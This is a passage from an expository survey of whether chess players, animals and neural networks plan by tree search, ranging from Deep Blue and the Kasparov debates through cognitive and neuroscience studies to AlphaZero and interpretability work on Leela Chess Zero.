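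plies to the search. With their *b* of four or five after pruning, the extra speed was worth between 0.43 and 0.5 of a ply.

Their value for *b* was a rough estimate. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion in three minutes, the average time for a move. With *b* = 5, that is enough for 15 plies, more than was reported in the press, though the extensions must have used some of those positions. A higher *b* would strengthen the argument, because with *b* = 7.5 doubling the speed would add only about a third of a ply.

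Kasparov and other grandmasters noticed a much bigger change, especially that Deep Blue now played differently in different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata thought it had better opening knowledge, scored positions more accurately and recognized patterns that changed the value of a piece, such as an arrangement of pawns that could make a bishop worth more. They based this on the games and on statements by two people who had worked on the machine, since IBM had published little about its chess knowledge.

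Simon had long expected selectivity to matter more than speed. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a 1996 New York Times report, says he admitted that he had not foreseen the role of brute force. Earlier evidence against him came from the 1980 world computer championship, where Belle, a machine with special chess hardware, tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, and then convincingly won the play-off. *Computer Chess and Search*, a 1991 survey, describes this as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge.

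Both views may be right, because added chess knowledge may explain why Deep Blue played better in 1997 than in 1996, even if its strength depended on search. More detailed information about bishops helped because the program could apply it to billions of positions. Without search, it would have fallen into simple traps despite having the same information.

### Seeing and counting

In the first game of their 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn. Kasparov, in *The day that I sensed a new kind of intelligence*, wrote that he might have done the same in its place. The move broke up his pawns and left his king somewhat exposed, though he could see no forced way for the machine to recover the pawn. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so the move was not a real sacrifice. He asked whether a move is intelligent if a computer makes it for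 completely different reasons from a human's.

By 2010 Kasparov was more dismissive. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), he wrote that such a machine counts up the values of the pieces, analyses a few billion moves and counts again. He compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock. He thought that in human chess, judging a handful of moves correctly matters far more than searching ever deeper. People also calculate. In a 1999 game he pictured the winning position fifteen moves ahead, but he called this unusual and later found he had missed a shorter win.

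Kasparov also says that he exploited the difference later in the 1996 match by slightly changing the order of moves in a well-known opening. The machine couldn't meaningfully compare the new position with similar ones in its database, so it began calculating and failed to find a good plan. He wrote that a person would have judged the change meaningless and moved on. The blog post *daniel dennett exceeds his competence* (2007) gives a similar example. If someone adds a pawn that makes no difference to a position, a person recognizes the similarity, but the computer analyses everything again. Chess programs save results from earlier searches, but they normally look them up by the exact arrangement of the pieces, so an extra pawn makes the saved results useless.

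Searle argued that Kasparov, unlike Deep Blue, was conscious and knew what he was doing. Kasparov was studying a board, planning a strategy and probably thinking about earlier matches, and Searle wrote that nothing remotely like this happened inside Deep Blue. It manipulated symbols, which stood for pieces and moves only because its programmers interpreted them that way. He illustrated this with the Chess Room, in which a man who doesn't know chess sits in a locked room and receives symbols that mean nothing to him. The man looks up what to do in a rule book and hands back other symbols, which win games. He doesn't understand chess, so Searle concluded that no computer could understand it just by running the same program.

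One answer is the systems reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes for Searle's original example about Chinese. According to this reply, the example focuses on the wrong agent. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, and the whole system may understand what he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorize the book and still not understand. This is hard to imagine with Deep Blue's program, since a man who worked through two positions a second would need about 570 years for a single move. That is a reason to be cautious about intuitions of what the man would understand, though it doesn't refute Searle.

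The systems reply, like the stopping claim, holds that a whole can have an ability its parts lack, and Searle accepts this about brains. Searle therefore cannot reach his conclusion from the man's ignorance alone. He also needs his separate claim that the biology of the brain can produce understanding but manipulating symbols never can.

### McDermott's reply

McDermott agreed that Deep Blue wasn't really intelligent, but he rejected the usual reason, that it only searches "blindly". In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the long version of his newspaper article, McDermott (1997) answers that if the stopping claim is true, even the computations of a truly intelligent computer would seem just as blind.

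McDermott supposes that most of a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions she has studied. She isn't aware of the comparisons. The right position just occurs to her, and people call this insight. If a computer did the same thing, people could watch it laboriously check the 10,000 positions, and they would call it blind. He concludes that if the unconscious version produces intelligent results, so does the computer's version.

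Comparing a position with memories, as in this example, requires no looking ahead, so the example doesn't depend on grandmasters searching as Deep Blue did. A program that used hash-coding might even find an exact match without going through the other memories. McDermott therefore shows that "blind" describes any method whose steps are fully visible, and that blindness can't be used to distinguish people from machines. He doesn't show that both use the same method, though he did see one similarity. He wrote that a record of Deep Blue's calculations would make sense to a chess master, and that this was why IBM wouldn't give Kasparov the records during the match.

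McDermott compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. A year earlier, in the New York Times report, the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, that a machine can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping. The two men disagreed about whether thinking, like flying, can be done by any method, and hardly at all about what the machine did.

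### "What do neurons know about chess?"

Dennett went further in *Higher Games*, an article for MIT Technology Review (2007). Many commentators had insisted that Deep Blue's methods were entirely unlike Kasparov's, and he thought they were wrong. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Neither Deep Blue nor Kasparov can search the whole chess tree.
2. Both therefore prune it by taking calculated risks, many of which they or others worked out in advance. Deep Blue relied on its designers for this, and Kasparov on coaches, books and earlier players.
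3. Neurons know nothing about chess, so any work they do must use brute force of one sort or another.
4. Nobody has described a way of doing this work that isn't computational. To say that Kasparov uses "insight" or "intuition" only means that he doesn't know how he does it.
5. So there is no evidence that Kasparov's means are so very unlike Deep Blue's.

Dennett acknowledges in the article that Deep Blue's and Kasparov's search trees no doubt had dramatically different shapes. On The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, the day after the match, he said that people who didn't know how Deep Blue worked would be very impressed with its intuitive powers. On the same programme, Hubert Dreyfus called what the machine did meaningless calculation.

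Kasparov soon confirmed Dennett's point. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he wrote that in the second game the machine had passed up a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". At the end of that game, Deep Blue made a mistake that would have let him escape with a draw, but he resigned because he assumed that it had calculated everything. He had credited the machine with human judgement when he couldn't see how it had chosen a move, and then with more calculation than it had done.

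The problem with step 3 is that it changes the meaning of "brute force". The phrase usually means trying a very large number of candidates with little selection. A 1997 commentary on the Washington Examiner website uses it this way to contrast machines that score billions of positions with programs that try to copy human pattern recognition. In step 3, it means computation by parts that don't understand the task.

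| Case | Tries very many candidates? | Do the smallest parts lack understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue in the middle of a game | Yes | Yes |
| Deep Blue playing a stored opening move | No | Yes |
| A pocket calculator adding 47 and 38 | No | Yes |
| A locksmith trying 10,000 settings | Yes | Yes |
| Kasparov choosing a move | In dispute | Yes |

The last column is the same for every case, so it can't settle the dispute about Kasparov. Kasparov's neurons have no knowledge of chess, which supports the stopping claim, but as with the calculator, it doesn't follow that they search.

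Step 5 doesn't follow from our ignorance either. We can have evidence that two methods differ without knowing how one of them works. Suppose a shopkeeper has no idea how her assistant adds up bills. If he often forgets to carry a 1 and slows down when the numbers are long, she can still tell that he isn't using the till. Kasparov's trick in the opening is evidence of this kind, though it comes from an interested party and a single game. And if we don't know how Kasparov's brain finds its moves, we can't claim to know that it searches.

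Dennett expected readers to accuse him of begging the question, and his wording is more cautious than the argument. He writes that Kasparov's brain is, "so far as we know", a massively parallel search engine with outstanding methods of pruning. He denies only that Kasparov chose moves by entirely different means. On the best reading, this is a hypothesis. Heuristic search was the most successful detailed account of how anything chooses good chess moves, so it was reasonable to suppose, until a better account appeared, that Kasparov's brain did something similar. The hypothesis had rivals even in 2007, such as recognition from memory, and the program AlphaZero later made a neural network's evaluations central to computer chess.

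The hypothesis is also more plausible because it describes the search as parallel. Suppose 35 groups of brain cells each scored one legal move at the same time, and the strongest response determined the choice. This would be a search of 35 candidates, only one ply deep, whereas Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions. Dennett could then be right that Kasparov and Deep Blue both search, and Kasparov could be right that human chess depends more on judging a few moves well than on looking far ahead.

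### How to find a hidden search

To show that a grandmaster unconsciously searches through chess positions, researchers would need to find brain activity representing positions that aren't on the board and that she doesn't report considering. They would also have to show that her brain evaluates these positions and that the results affect her move. For example, if they disrupted the activity representing one continuation, she should misjudge the moves that lead to it but not the others. Finding cells that respond to an exposed king on the board wouldn't be enough, because that would be evidence of evaluation but not of search.

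Timing could also help show whether she is searching. If she is, extra plausible moves should slow her down, as an extra dial slows the locksmith. But a parallel search might take the same time with 5 moves as with 35, so a constant time wouldn't rule out a search.

A rough calculation makes a hidden search on Deep Blue's scale unlikely. McDermott writes that each neuron carries out hundreds of tiny operations a second. If the number is 200, and evaluating a position takes 100 of these steps in a row, one group of neurons could evaluate two positions a second. The brain would need 100 million such groups to match Deep Blue. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each group could have 860, with none left for seeing the board. The same calculation allows a hidden search of several hundred positions.

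### Differences that remain

Kasparov differed from Deep Blue in ways that don't depend on what his neurons were doing or on the meaning of "brute force". McDermott called the machine unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess, but it couldn't recognize a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game afterwards.

Deep Blue also learned much less than Kasparov did. According to IBM publicity quoted in a 1997 mailing-list post, *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, the program didn't learn about its opponent as it played. Its team could adjust it between games. Kasparov wrote after the 1996 match that he had worked out the machine's priorities and changed his play accordingly, but that it couldn't do the same to him.

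Kasparov could also have learned a new board game in an afternoon. Deep Blue's engineers had built the rules of chess into its chips, so they would have had to redesign the machine to play a different one. Dennett conceded part of this on the NewsHour. He called chess programming an offshoot of the most interesting work in artificial intelligence, and said he found work on a humanoid robot more promising because real intelligence needs a body that can act in the world.

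The last difference is experience. Time's *Can Machines Think?* noted in 1996 that Kasparov was gloomy after losing the first game, and asked whether Deep Blue could ever "feel deeply blue". Searle thought no program could by itself produce consciousness. Dennett saw no such barrier, but he too wrote that existing computers couldn't be bored, embarrassed or anxious about losing other players' respect. He thought this was connected with the computers' one obvious weakness as players, that they didn't know when to accept a draw.

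We can infer little about later machines from Deep Blue's narrowness. In *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, Friedel (2026) quotes Kasparov as saying that brute computing force now rules artificial intelligence. He seems to mean the amount of computing power, which is another use of the phrase. Kasparov also says that recognizing a face is extraordinarily difficult to automate, although phones have done it for years. None of these four differences depends on whether a machine searches. A pocket calculator doesn't search, yet it is even narrower than Deep Blue and learns and feels nothing.

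## How much people search: evidence from behaviour and the brain

Dennett's description of Kasparov's brain as a search engine was a hypothesis about people, so studying chess machines can't confirm it. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how much people search, first by asking chess players to think aloud and later by fitting programs to people's moves. More recently, neuroscientists have recorded brain activity that represents paths an animal has not yet taken.

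### What grandmasters do differently

Adriaan de Groot published the classic study of how chess players think in 1946. He asked grandmasters and other strong players to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. The grandmasters chose better moves than the other players, but they didn't look much further ahead or consider many more possibilities. They were also much better at rebuilding a position from memory after seeing it for a few seconds.

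In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon tested how well a chess master, a good club player and a beginner could reconstruct positions from memory. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master lost nearly all of this advantage, so he didn't simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon concluded that he recognized familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and that these brought suitable moves to mind.

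Later versions of the theory add larger patterns called "templates". *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes a chunk as three or four pieces, and a template as a fixed core with slots that a player can quickly fill in. Players store typical moves with both. In this theory, the stored patterns suggest candidate moves, and a player can still search by imagining a move, the opponent's replies and her own answers, then evaluating the result.

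Other studies did find that stronger players search deeper. In one, Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet (2004) used difficult positions and reported that skilled players also search more. Both this and de Groot's result could hold if people search only as far as the position requires. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* provides evidence from gem-collecting puzzles that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. At each depth, the program that best matched people's first moves was most often the one that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required. In chess, likewise, a grandmaster and a club player may search equally far if four plies are enough, but differ when the solution takes ten.

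Recognition can also make deeper search possible. A player who considers ten moves at every turn examines 10 + 100 = 110 positions to look two plies ahead. If she recognizes the three moves worth considering at each turn, she can look four plies ahead by examining about as many positions, 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120.

Studies of chess under time pressure have not settled whether recognition or looking ahead matters more to skill. Recognition is fast and looking ahead is slow, so a player who relies on recognition should lose less strength when time is short. Gobet and Simon reported in 1996 that Kasparov played only slightly below his usual strength when he faced several strong opponents at once and had much less time for each move. But in a 1992 review, Dennis Holding argued that conditions meant to disrupt search and spare recognition seemed to harm experts more than novices.

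### Stopping at a loss

A searcher also has to decide which sequences of choices to abandon. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked people to plan sequences that brought gains and losses. They found that participants stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as it led to a large loss.

Suppose one sequence loses 100 points and then wins 140, while another wins 20 and then loses 10. The first is worth 40 points and the second 10, but somebody who stops searching at the loss of 100 won't discover this. People kept pruning this way even when it was overwhelmingly counterproductive, and a general dislike of losses didn't fully explain it. Huys and colleagues call the pruning Pavlovian because large losses trigger it reflexively. Deep Blue's alpha-beta algorithm also prunes, but it never misses a better line by doing so.

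These mistakes are good evidence that people evaluate sequences step by step. Someone who had learned the total value of each sequence would have no reason to ignore the gains that come after a loss.

### A model of four-in-a-row

Chess is so complicated that nobody has found it easy to predict an individual player's moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, therefore used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue. Their model chooses a move as follows:

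1. It overlooks some features of the board at random, to imitate lapses of attention.
2. It lists possible moves and scores the resulting positions. The evaluation function counts the remaining features, such as three pieces in a row, multiplies each count by a weight and adds some random noise.
3. It prunes moves with low scores.
4. It takes the most promising line so far and adds the opponent's possible replies, or its own next moves, to the end of that line.
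5. It works backwards from the new scores by minimax, which may make a different line the most promising.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it stops, at a random point, and plays the best move it has found.

For example, suppose Black has two moves, which score 2.3 and 1.8. The program examines the first and finds that White has replies worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White will choose the reply worth 0.3, so the first move is now worth only 0.3, and the program turns to the second. It therefore searches some lines much more deeply than others.

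Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model's weights, lapse rate, noise level, pruning and tree size to each player, then tested the model in several ways.

| Test | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting moves not used in the fitting | 40 players | 40.8% correct |
| Predicting which of two moves a player prefers | 40 players | 58.6% correct (guessing gives 50%) |
| Predicting how long players think | 40 players | Average correlation 0.35 |
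| Predicting which squares players look at | 10 players | Average correlation 0.54 |
| Telling the model's play from people's | 30 observers | 55.4% correct (guessing gives 50%) |

A score of 40.8% is far above chance, since random choice among 20 empty squares would be right 5% of the time. It is hard to say how much better a model could do, because people don't always make the same move in the same position. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* estimates the highest score a model could reach, using neural networks trained on a very large number of games.

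A model's success in predicting moves doesn't show that players search. Someone who had memorized the results of the model's searches would make the same moves without searching, as Shannon's chess dictionary would. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared their model with 22 alternatives and found that removing the tree search made its predictions worse, but they could test only models that somebody had thought of.

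The thinking times and eye movements are more direct evidence. The model's match with players' eye movements depended partly on lines it had followed up to seven moves ahead. A player might look at an important square because she recognizes a threat there, without imagining any moves, but a match that depends on later moves is harder to explain this way.

### How depth changes with practice

In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions of four-in-a-row against computer opponents. They improved by about 90 points on the Elo rating scale, where a player with a 90-point advantage can expect to score about 63%. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one move, and lapses became less common. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Depth also increased among 1,000 users of a phone app who had each played at least 100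 games. In *Searching for answers* (2023), Gobet and Waters accept that players searched more deeply as they improved.

Recognition seems to have contributed to experts' deeper search. In a memory experiment with 38 people, experts were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts see these features more clearly, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time and search further ahead.

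The depth to which players search is less certain than the finding that it increases with practice. The model fitted people best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players said they looked ahead and more than earlier studies had found. People could be searching without being aware of it, as McDermott pointed out about chess. But the model often continues to search after its choice has stopped changing, and the estimated depth is lower with a rule that ends the search when a change becomes unlikely. Players still search more deeply with practice under the versions of this rule that van Opheusden and colleagues tried.

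In one experiment, thirty people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. Their estimated search depth rose with the time allowed, which supports the measure of depth, but they didn't play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper.

People seem to search much less when a game is new. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented or adapted 121 board games, most of which their participants had never seen. In one experiment, 302 people played each other in 40 of these games and in noughts and crosses, making 9,892 moves in total. No one played the same game more than once.

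Collins and colleagues compared three models. The first chose moves at random. The second searched about five moves deep, like the model of practised four-in-a-row players. The third looked only one move ahead and scored each move by how far it advanced the player's own line or blocked the opponent's. The higher a move's score, the more likely the model was to choose it.

The one-move model predicted people's moves best in 37 of the 41 games. On a geometric average, it assigned the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the deep model did. It did less well on noughts and crosses, which people already knew, and on some games in which completing a line loses. Late in a game, when fewer moves remained, deeper versions predicted about as well.

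The deep model also used a more sophisticated evaluation function, so its poorer predictions can't be attributed to depth alone. In another experiment, though, 238 people estimated how new games would turn out without playing them, and the one-move model matched their answers less well when it was made to search more deeply.

Looking one move ahead is still a search, as in the Nim example, but it needed about 500 times fewer evaluations than the deep model. De Groot's result may therefore hold only among skilled players. Beginners may quickly learn to look further ahead, while strong players and grandmasters differ mainly in which moves they consider.

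### Thinking longer when it helps

If planning is a search, people should plan more when the result is worth the time. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues describe planning as building a tree one mental operation at a time. Their ideal planner maximizes the plan's expected reward minus a penalty for each operation. This uses Russell and Wefald's theory of when to stop thinking to study human planning.

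Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, studied how long people stop to think when moving through a maze of 4 by 4 squares. They asked 94 people online to find a hidden reward and then return to it from random squares as often as they could. Each maze lasted 20 seconds, so stopping to think left less time to move. People thought longer when the reward was further away, and before their first step from a new starting square.

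Jensen and colleagues built a neural network with the same choice between moving and thinking. A move took 400 milliseconds. Simulating a path of up to eight moves and predicting whether it would reach the reward took 120 milliseconds. The simulated path then became part of the network's input. The network became more likely to take the path's first step if the path reached the reward, and less likely if it didn't. This is generate-and-test, except that a failed candidate becomes less probable instead of being eliminated.

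The network learned during training when to imagine a path. After training, it did so about 30% of the time, mostly when it was far from the reward or early in an attempt. It collected fewer rewards when Jensen and colleagues prevented it from imagining paths, or when they kept the number of imagined paths the same but shuffled their timing.

The network also tended to imagine paths where people paused, but the match was weak. Its tendency to imagine a path had a correlation of 0.19 with people's thinking times, compared with 0.27 for distance to the reward. After allowing for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07, which corresponds to about half a percent of the variation. People therefore think longer when they have more to plan, but their thinking times give little evidence that they plan the way this network does.

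### Possible paths in the hippocampus

Rats provide more direct evidence, because researchers can record many of their brain cells at once. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, contains cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. These cells can also fire when the rat is somewhere else, and researchers can then work out which place the activity represents.

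Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, recorded such cells in rats running through a maze with several paths. The cells' activity alternated constantly between representing one upcoming path and another, with each path taking one cycle of about 125 milliseconds. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* reports that the alternation could continue for many cycles, and suggests that the hippocampus can represent possibilities in general, not only past or expected experiences. Robinson and Brandon (2021), in *Skipping ahead*, report that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also represents future paths in alternating cycles.

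This is good evidence that a brain represents more than one option, but not that it evaluates them. A rat's brain might represent both arms of a fork in turn even after the rat has decided where to go.

Jensen and colleagues looked for signs of evaluation in earlier recordings of rats, from 37 sessions with 187 to 333 cells each. The rats had to alternate between a "home" place, where they had found a reward, and a different, unpredictable place. While a rat stood still before setting off, its place cells sometimes fired in a sequence that traced a path through the maze. Researchers call such a sequence a replay, even if the rat has never taken that path.

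The replays avoided walls more than chance would predict and often passed through the home location. The rat was more likely to take the first step of a replayed path if the replay reached home than if it didn't. This difference didn't appear when the rat was about to look for a reward whose location it didn't know, in which case no replay could count as a success. When a rat had at least three replays before setting off for home, the later ones were more likely than the first to reach home.

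We would expect all this if the rat were testing paths and changing its plan in response, but other explanations remain possible. A rat that already intended to take the right path might be more likely to replay it, so the intention would cause both the replay and the movement. Later replays may have seemed more successful partly because rats stopped replaying after a success. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they can read their network's plan directly but not a rat's.

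Finding replay isn't enough to show that someone is planning, because replay also has other uses. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they replayed paths they had visited less often recently, which seemed to help preserve memories.

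### Plans that settle all at once

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex suggest a different method. When a monkey or mouse has to carry out a sequence of actions, separate groups of cells can represent all the steps at once. One group may stand for "left at the second step" and another for "left at the third".

Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, propose that such groups can find a plan as well as remember one. In their "spacetime attractor", each group of cells stands for being at one place after a certain number of moves. Groups excite each other if an animal could get from one place to the other in one move, and groups that stand for different places at the same time inhibit each other. When the network has settled,

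activity of a group ∝ reward factor × support from the step before × support from the step after.

The reward factor is larger for a place that will contain a reward at that time. Each place receives support from all its neighbouring places, and the network scales the activities for each step so that they add up to 100%.

For example, a rat at a fork can go left and then to X, or right and then to Y, where there is food. In this example, the network starts with no preference, and the food multiplies the activity for Y by three. In a simplified version, each round updates the groups for the second step and then those for the first.

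| Round | Left, then X | Right, then Y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 4% | 96% |

The preference for Y makes "right" more active at the first step, which in turn supports Y. The network activates both paths from the beginning rather than following one to its end before starting the other.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The network starts with several possibilities, favours those that lead to rewards and suppresses the rest, so one could call it a parallel search. But it doesn't build a tree or score each complete path. To plan six moves among 16 places, it needs 16 × 7 = 112 groups, one for each place at present and after each move. If four moves are possible from every place, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves, and no group represents a whole sequence.

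The network can do this only because its connections already reflect which places are next to each other. Jensen and colleagues therefore expect the method to work best in familiar surroundings and think that slower, sequential search remains useful in new ones. They describe the settling as a kind of recognition, and suggest that it could also guide a search towards promising paths.

Jensen and colleagues' evidence comes from simulations. They trained ordinary neural networks to collect rewards that changed with both place and time, and these networks developed connections much like those of the spacetime attractor. Networks trained on simpler tasks didn't reliably develop such connections. This supports the claim that settling is an efficient way to solve the harder task, but an animal's brain may use another method. Jensen and colleagues write that existing data don't allow an explicit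 test of their theory.

*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) compares a related model with recordings of brain cells in monkeys. In one experiment, monkeys planned three movements of a cursor through a maze. The model represents all three steps at once, and the possible moves at each step compete until one plan remains. Its simulated cells resemble the monkeys' cells, including some that respond only to a particular movement at a particular step.

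Like Newell and Simon's rules for people thinking aloud, this model had to match data the researchers already knew. The match still counts against theories in which brain activity can represent only one step of a plan at a time. But a monkey could have found the plan by sequential search and then held all its steps in memory.

### Telling the methods apart

Tree search fits the evidence from games best when players have some experience but still meet positions they don't know. It explains why they miss good lines of play that begin with a loss, and why the estimated depth of their search changes with practice and thinking time. Recognition better explains how a chess master sees promising moves within seconds, and parallel settling better explains brain cells that together represent a whole plan.

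Habit is enough when the same action keeps producing the same result. Animals with damage to the prefrontal cortex can still learn a fixed response to a signal and repeat a choice, but they have difficulty when a good choice becomes a bad one. Someone who takes her usual turn on the way home may likewise not need to plan or search through a tree of options, even though a search program could predict where she will turn.

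Thinking times alone can't distinguish sequential search from a network settling on an answer. Extra routes should slow a person who searches sequentially, but she may ignore most of them. A network may also settle slowly when two routes are almost equally good.

Stimulating cells would be a stronger test. If the prefrontal cortex works like a spacetime attractor, activating the cells that represent "at the well in three moves" should make an animal more likely to reach the well after three moves, and should also change the activity that represents the earlier steps. These cells would not exist if the brain represented only one step at a time.

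## Neural networks with and without explicit search, from AlphaGo to 2026

Researchers can read every number in an artificial neural network, change a few, and see whether its output changes. They can rarely examine a brain this way. Many game programs combine a network with a separate search, so researchers can switch off the search and measure how much worse the program plays.

AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Deep Blue's designers had written an evaluation function for chess, but nobody had managed to write a good one for Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that Go programs had to learn how to evaluate positions, at first from records of games and later by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, started with only the rules and a network with random weights.

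### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

For any position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The probabilities direct the search, and the estimate does the job of Shannon's piece count. The program then carries out a Monte Carlo tree search:

1. From the present position, it keeps taking the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
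2. The network estimates the result from there and gives a probability to each move that could follow.
3. The program adds this estimate to the average for every move on the path.
4. It starts again from the present position. After 1,600 rounds, it picks a move according to how often it has tried each one.

The score in step 1 is

average result so far + *c* × probability × √(all rounds so far) ÷ (1 + rounds spent on this move),

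where *c* is a constant and an untried move has an average of 0. The first part favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves the network rates as probable, but it shrinks as the program spends rounds on them.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, but every look at A returns 0.1 and every look at B returns 0.6. With *c* = 1, the search goes like this:

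| Rounds | Spent on A | Spent on B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 14 |

At first the program tries only A. In the sixth round it tries B, which turns out to be better, and by the twentieth it has tried B in 70% of the rounds. Training then uses gradient descent to move the network's probabilities towards 30% for A and 70% for B, and its estimate of the game's result towards the actual result. The next search therefore starts from a better guess.

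In this one machine, the network determines where to search, and it learned to do so from earlier searches. The series of searches began with random weights and the rules of Go, which contain no skill. Dennett expected this kind of history behind any selective generator of candidates.

AlphaZero used the same method for chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong, though it had to train a separate network for each game. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. Critics complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish,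 but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

Dennett's description of Kasparov's brain as a search engine with outstanding pruning fits AlphaZero better than it fits Deep Blue. But AlphaZero still examined about 40,000 times as many positions a second as Schaeffer estimated people do.

### Playing without the search

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero's network alone, by having it play the move it rated most probable.

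| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, the 2015 version that beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, the 2016 version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as a program that had used search to beat a professional player. But adding search raised the network's rating by 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would score about one point in 211,000 games against the full program.

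Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this further in chess, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They used the chess engine Stockfish to score the available moves in positions from ten million games, which produced about 15 billion examples, and trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these scores. The resulting program predicts a score for each legal move and plays the one with the highest. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level there, but only about 2,300 against other programs.

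When the network was winning easily, it rated nearly every move as certain to win, so it could play one after another without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the best moves in such positions.

Comparing the predictions for about 35 legal moves is a search one ply deep, as in the Nim example. But the program never generates the opponent's replies, so strong chess doesn't require looking far ahead, at least outside the network. The network isn't a chess dictionary either, since most positions in a game are new to it. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes Ruoss and colleagues' work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. The result supports the search claim as an account of how the network got its skill, because Stockfish searched to produce the training examples. It counts against the claim that every strong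 player must search a tree while playing, unless the network does so internally.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* presents another network that gives some reason to suspect this. In one position, the network advances a pawn to trap White's rook if White has a pawn on b2, but not if the b2 pawn is missing. Its moves alone can't show whether it has learned a pattern that includes the b2 pawn or works out the rook's escape.

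### Looking for future moves inside a network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a free program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates every list at each layer. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this network takes future moves into account when it runs without an outside search.

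Suppose a puzzle has the following solution. White's knight gives check on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The square h4 is empty at the start, and no piece will land there until the third ply. If the network prefers the knight move merely because it is a check near an exposed king, its numbers for h4 should matter little. Jenner and colleagues tested this with a method called activation patching:

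1. Take a puzzle with one best line that Leela solves.
2. Make a second version with a small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the solution.
3. Run the network on both versions and save its numbers at every layer.
4. Run it on the original again, but at one layer replace the list for one square with the list from the spoiled version.
5. Measure how far the probability of the correct first move falls, then repeat this for other squares and layers.

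They measured the fall in log odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. A drop from 90% to 50% and a drop from 50% to 10% both count as 2.2, so the measure doesn't depend much on how confident the network was initially.

The squares of certain future moves were unusually important. Jenner and colleagues found parts of the network that carry information between the squares of earlier and later moves, in both directions. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a simple program that read the network's internal values predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Such predictions show only that the information is present. The patching experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that the network uses such information to choose its first move.

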